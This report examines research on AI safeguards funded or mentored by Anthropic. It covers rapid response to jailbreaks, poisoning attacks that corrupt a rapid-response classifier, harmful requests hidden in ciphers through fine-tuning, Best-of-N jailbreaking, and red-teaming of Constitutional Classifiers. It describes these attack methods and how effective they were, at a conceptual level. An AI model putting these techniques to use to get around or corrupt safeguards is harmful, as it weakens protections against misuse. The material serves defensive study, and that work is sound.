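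Their opponents argued instead that researchers at an AI company have strong financial reasons to believe that commercially useful work is also good for safety, and can come to believe this without being consciously dishonest. One critic compared them to scientists studying cigarette safety at a tobacco company. The same critic thought the lack of public complaints was weak evidence, in part because some former employees had signed nondisclosure agreements, although Anthropic has said it doesn't plan to enforce them.

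The original complaint doesn't apply to the five mentored papers in the table, which are all about attacks on safeguards or defences against such attacks. The argument about incentives still applies, because Anthropic needs working safeguards to sell its most capable models and would have a reason to fund this research even if it didn't care about safety. One of the programme's defenders was also uneasy about companies presenting techniques as safety research when their products would need them anyway.

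Hiring adds to the problem. Another defender conceded that junior people who want a job may not stand up to a more experienced mentor. At Anthropic, the mentor's employer is also the one most likely to hire them. Unflattering results have still come out. Wang and colleagues reported successful attacks on all three Claude 3 models they tested. Anthropic funded part of that work and later hired one of the two lead authors.

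## What the mentored projects found and what Anthropic used

Of the mentored papers, *Rapid Response* has had the clearest effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic cited it in May 2025 when explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4. There is much less evidence that the other mentored papers changed the company's safeguards, though several have useful results.

### How rapid response works

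Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of their release, so Peng and colleagues proposed repairing defences after each new attack. In their method, the developer observes a few successful jailbreaks. A language model then writes many similar ones, a step called "jailbreak proliferation", by summarising the strategy behind an example and applying it to a different harmful request. The developer uses the real and generated jailbreaks, along with harmless queries, to retrain a classifier that checks inputs.

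In 2024, the researchers tested the idea on a benchmark they built from six published families of attack. Some families hide the request, for example in a cipher, while others lead a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic or fill a long prompt with examples of harmful answers. Each family also had a variant left out of the defences' training data, to represent attackers who adapt. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier.

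The researchers compared five ways of using the generated examples:

- retraining the input classifier;
- having a language model write text-matching rules that filter out attacks;
- training a simple classifier on embeddings, which are numerical representations of prompts;
- showing the input classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt;
- adding a protective passage to the end of the user's prompt.

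Retraining the input classifier worked best. After the researchers had seen just one example from each family, retraining cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on known attacks and 93.6% on variants of them, relative to the original rates. The text-matching rules also did well on known attacks, cutting the success rate by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse on variants, as expected of rules that look for particular wording.

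When the researchers trained the classifier only on copies of the observed jailbreaks, known attacks and their variants succeeded 12% of the time on average. With up to 1,000 generated attempts per family, that rate fell to about 1.3%. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of examples. Using a more capable model to generate the examples helped less, and less consistently.

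Peng and colleagues said that preventing real misuse requires quick detection, quick updates, and individual failures that are fairly low-stakes. If a single answer can cause serious harm, a repair comes too late. The method works better if misuse requires a long series of exchanges, or if people tend to try a new jailbreak on something minor, like getting a model to swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

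### Rapid response at Anthropic

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it would rank newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and apply rapid response techniques, aiming to strengthen its classifiers within days to weeks. It called the research "an important part" of why it believed quick repairs were feasible. The ASL-3 standard requires such repairs, so Anthropic relied on a mentored paper to help justify releasing a model.

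Anthropic had also tested the method itself. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test using about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier classifier, split into two halves by date. Training on generated variations of the first half reduced the attack success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than the original benchmark because the prompts came from people trying to earn a bounty. But the same people may have used similar methods in both halves, which would make the second half easier to block.

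A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to create and one to two hours to evaluate, but putting it into production could take days. Retraining also raised the rate of wrongful blocks on one set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably fix this by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

Anthropic's wider plan fits the conditions in *Rapid Response* fairly well. To find jailbreaks, it offered bounties of up to $26,000, ran slower but more powerful classifiers on past conversations, and paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. It also expected that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, in which case a jailbreak that works for a day or two is of limited use. Anthropic predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available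 on at most one day in every five to ten. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that required only a little help from a model.

These two documents describe a test and a plan, but give no example of Anthropic using the method to repair a live system. Anthropic later called the method a key component of the ASL-3 safeguards, which suggests that the company carried out the plan.

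*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) also describes the method as deployed in production systems, including Anthropic's. It cites Anthropic's own May 2025 report, so this isn't independent confirmation, although the lead author lists affiliations with both Anthropic and Princeton.

They mainly warn that an attacker can try to plant a jailbreak that corrupts the classifier, because a developer using rapid response turns jailbreaks collected from attackers into training data. In their experiments, corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to make a classifier block nearly all harmless questions of a chosen kind. It could also make the classifier miss most harmful requests that mentioned a chosen theme. Peng and colleagues had already raised the general possibility that attackers would design jailbreaks to exploit a rapid response system.

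Huang and colleagues tested Meta's classifiers using examples generated by Google's Gemini models, so it is unclear how vulnerable Anthropic's system would be. The attack failed in one test when they generated the examples with a model that Meta had trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input, but they expected stronger versions of the attack to succeed. Anthropic's evaluation of each new classifier might reveal a sharp rise in wrongful blocks, but a weakness that appears only when a request mentions a particular theme would be much harder to notice.

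### A classifier for one kind of harm

For their bomb-making study, Wang and colleagues built a classifier by prompting GPT-4o to read the user's request and the model's answer together and work through a checklist. A separate program blocks the answer if any checklist item indicates a problem or if the classifier's response is in the wrong format, which can mean the user has manipulated the classifier.

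Every other defence the researchers tested had at least one weakness, and their classifier did better in many respects. But one of 321 known jailbreaks consistently broke it. In a public challenge, participants found six working attacks in over 3,000 attempts, and the researchers used those attacks to improve the classifier's instructions. Both failure rates are well under 1%, but an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works repeatedly.

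The design made the failure hard to fix. Most classifiers produce a score, so a developer can catch more attacks by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks, though this also causes more wrongful refusals. This classifier gave only a yes or no, and the researchers' attempts to improve it further either made it less capable or didn't make it more robust overall.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have adopted the design directly. The first Constitutional Classifiers, published about two months later, checked inputs and outputs separately. The 2026 version reads them together, but Cunningham and colleagues made that change after finding attacks that exploited the separation. Meta's Llama Guard could already read both sides of a conversation, so the similarity is only weak evidence that the idea came from the mentored project.

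### Probes for hidden codes

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* addresses attacks in which a customer fine-tunes a model on a secret code, then uses the code to ask for harmful help. Ordinary filters can't decode these requests, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught almost none of them. But the fine-tuned model must interpret a request to answer it, so its internal activations may reveal that the request is harmful.

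Youstra and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from several fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. They report over 99% detection as their main result. On three ciphers kept out of the training data, the probe's accuracy was 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5%, so one was slightly below that figure. The probe still did much better than some alternatives. On a cipher that hides a message in lines of poetry, it reached 99.3%, while a separate Claude model instructed to look for codes reached 80.7%.

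The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as "low to moderate", and lower than those of the other monitors they compared. Even a low rate can be a problem when nearly all requests are harmless. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the company gets about 100 false alarms for every harmful request. The researchers also didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

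*Constitutional Classifiers++* cites this paper twice, both times in a list of earlier work on probes. The team therefore knew about the research and thought it was related, which is unsurprising because Sharma and Perez worked on both papers. But the citations don't show that Anthropic's production probe came from the mentored project.

There are some reasons to doubt that it did. Anthropic had already published research on using probes to catch sleeper agents in April 2024. The two designs also differ, since the cipher probe reads one layer of the model at the end of the user's input, while Anthropic's reads every layer and keeps updating its assessment as the model answers. Cunningham and colleagues compare their training method most closely with a different group's work. The cipher project may still have made Sharma and Perez more confident that probes were worth developing, but a citation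 isn't enough to show that. The evidence for *Rapid Response* is much stronger because Anthropic described the method, tested it and explained what it was relying on the method for.

### What the attack research adds

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2025) is mainly useful for measuring risk. Hughes and colleagues found that an attacker's success rate rises predictably with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law for text, images and audio. A developer can therefore measure success over a fairly small number of attempts and forecast the success rate of a much more persistent attacker.

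This matters because a model that nearly always refuses in a short test may still be unsafe against someone who keeps trying. The forecast assumes that the trend continues and that the developer doesn't notice the repeated attempts and block the attacker.

Other researchers later developed a defence that has a language model assess each prompt repeatedly before the main model answers. It blocked all of the successful jailbreaks they took from the original study and 99.8% of those from their own replication. But those jailbreaks had succeeded against models without the defence, so the tests didn't measure how well it would work against attackers trying to beat it.

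Kaunismaa and colleagues studied another limit of safeguards. Someone may be able to take the answers a protected model is allowed to give and use them to train a model that lacks the same protection.

### Comparison with the staff-built classifiers

The two Constitutional Classifiers papers contain evidence that would have been hard to gather during a fellowship. Anthropic paid outsiders to spend thousands of hours attacking the systems and measured refusals on Claude's real traffic.

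The best-known results in the first paper come from two different systems. Sharma and colleagues had people attack a prototype for over 3,000 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product. The revised version refused far less and cost less to run, but the researchers tested it with automated attacks instead of human ones.

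| System | Red teaming by people | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Over 3,000 hours | About 44% | More than the revised version |
| 2025 revised version | None in the paper | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| 2026 production system | 1,736 hours | 0.05% | About 1% |

Anthropic also held a public challenge with early classifiers, which did less well. Anthropic reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four of them went on to answer all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, so the classifiers made jailbreaking slow and difficult but didn't prevent it.

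The 2026 system did better. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It refused about 0.05% of requests, a modest improvement on the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their version of the previous generation. They report a 40-fold reduction in computation, but that is relative to a more demanding classifier they had built along the way. Compared with their version of the previous generation, the reduction was about 29-fold.

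Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four. The final system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate precisely how much harder.

The mentored work on rapid response complements the staff's work on Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic called central to its ASL-3 protections. Rapid response works by retraining a classifier, and these classifiers occasionally need repairs. Expert attackers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the 2026 system, although Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.
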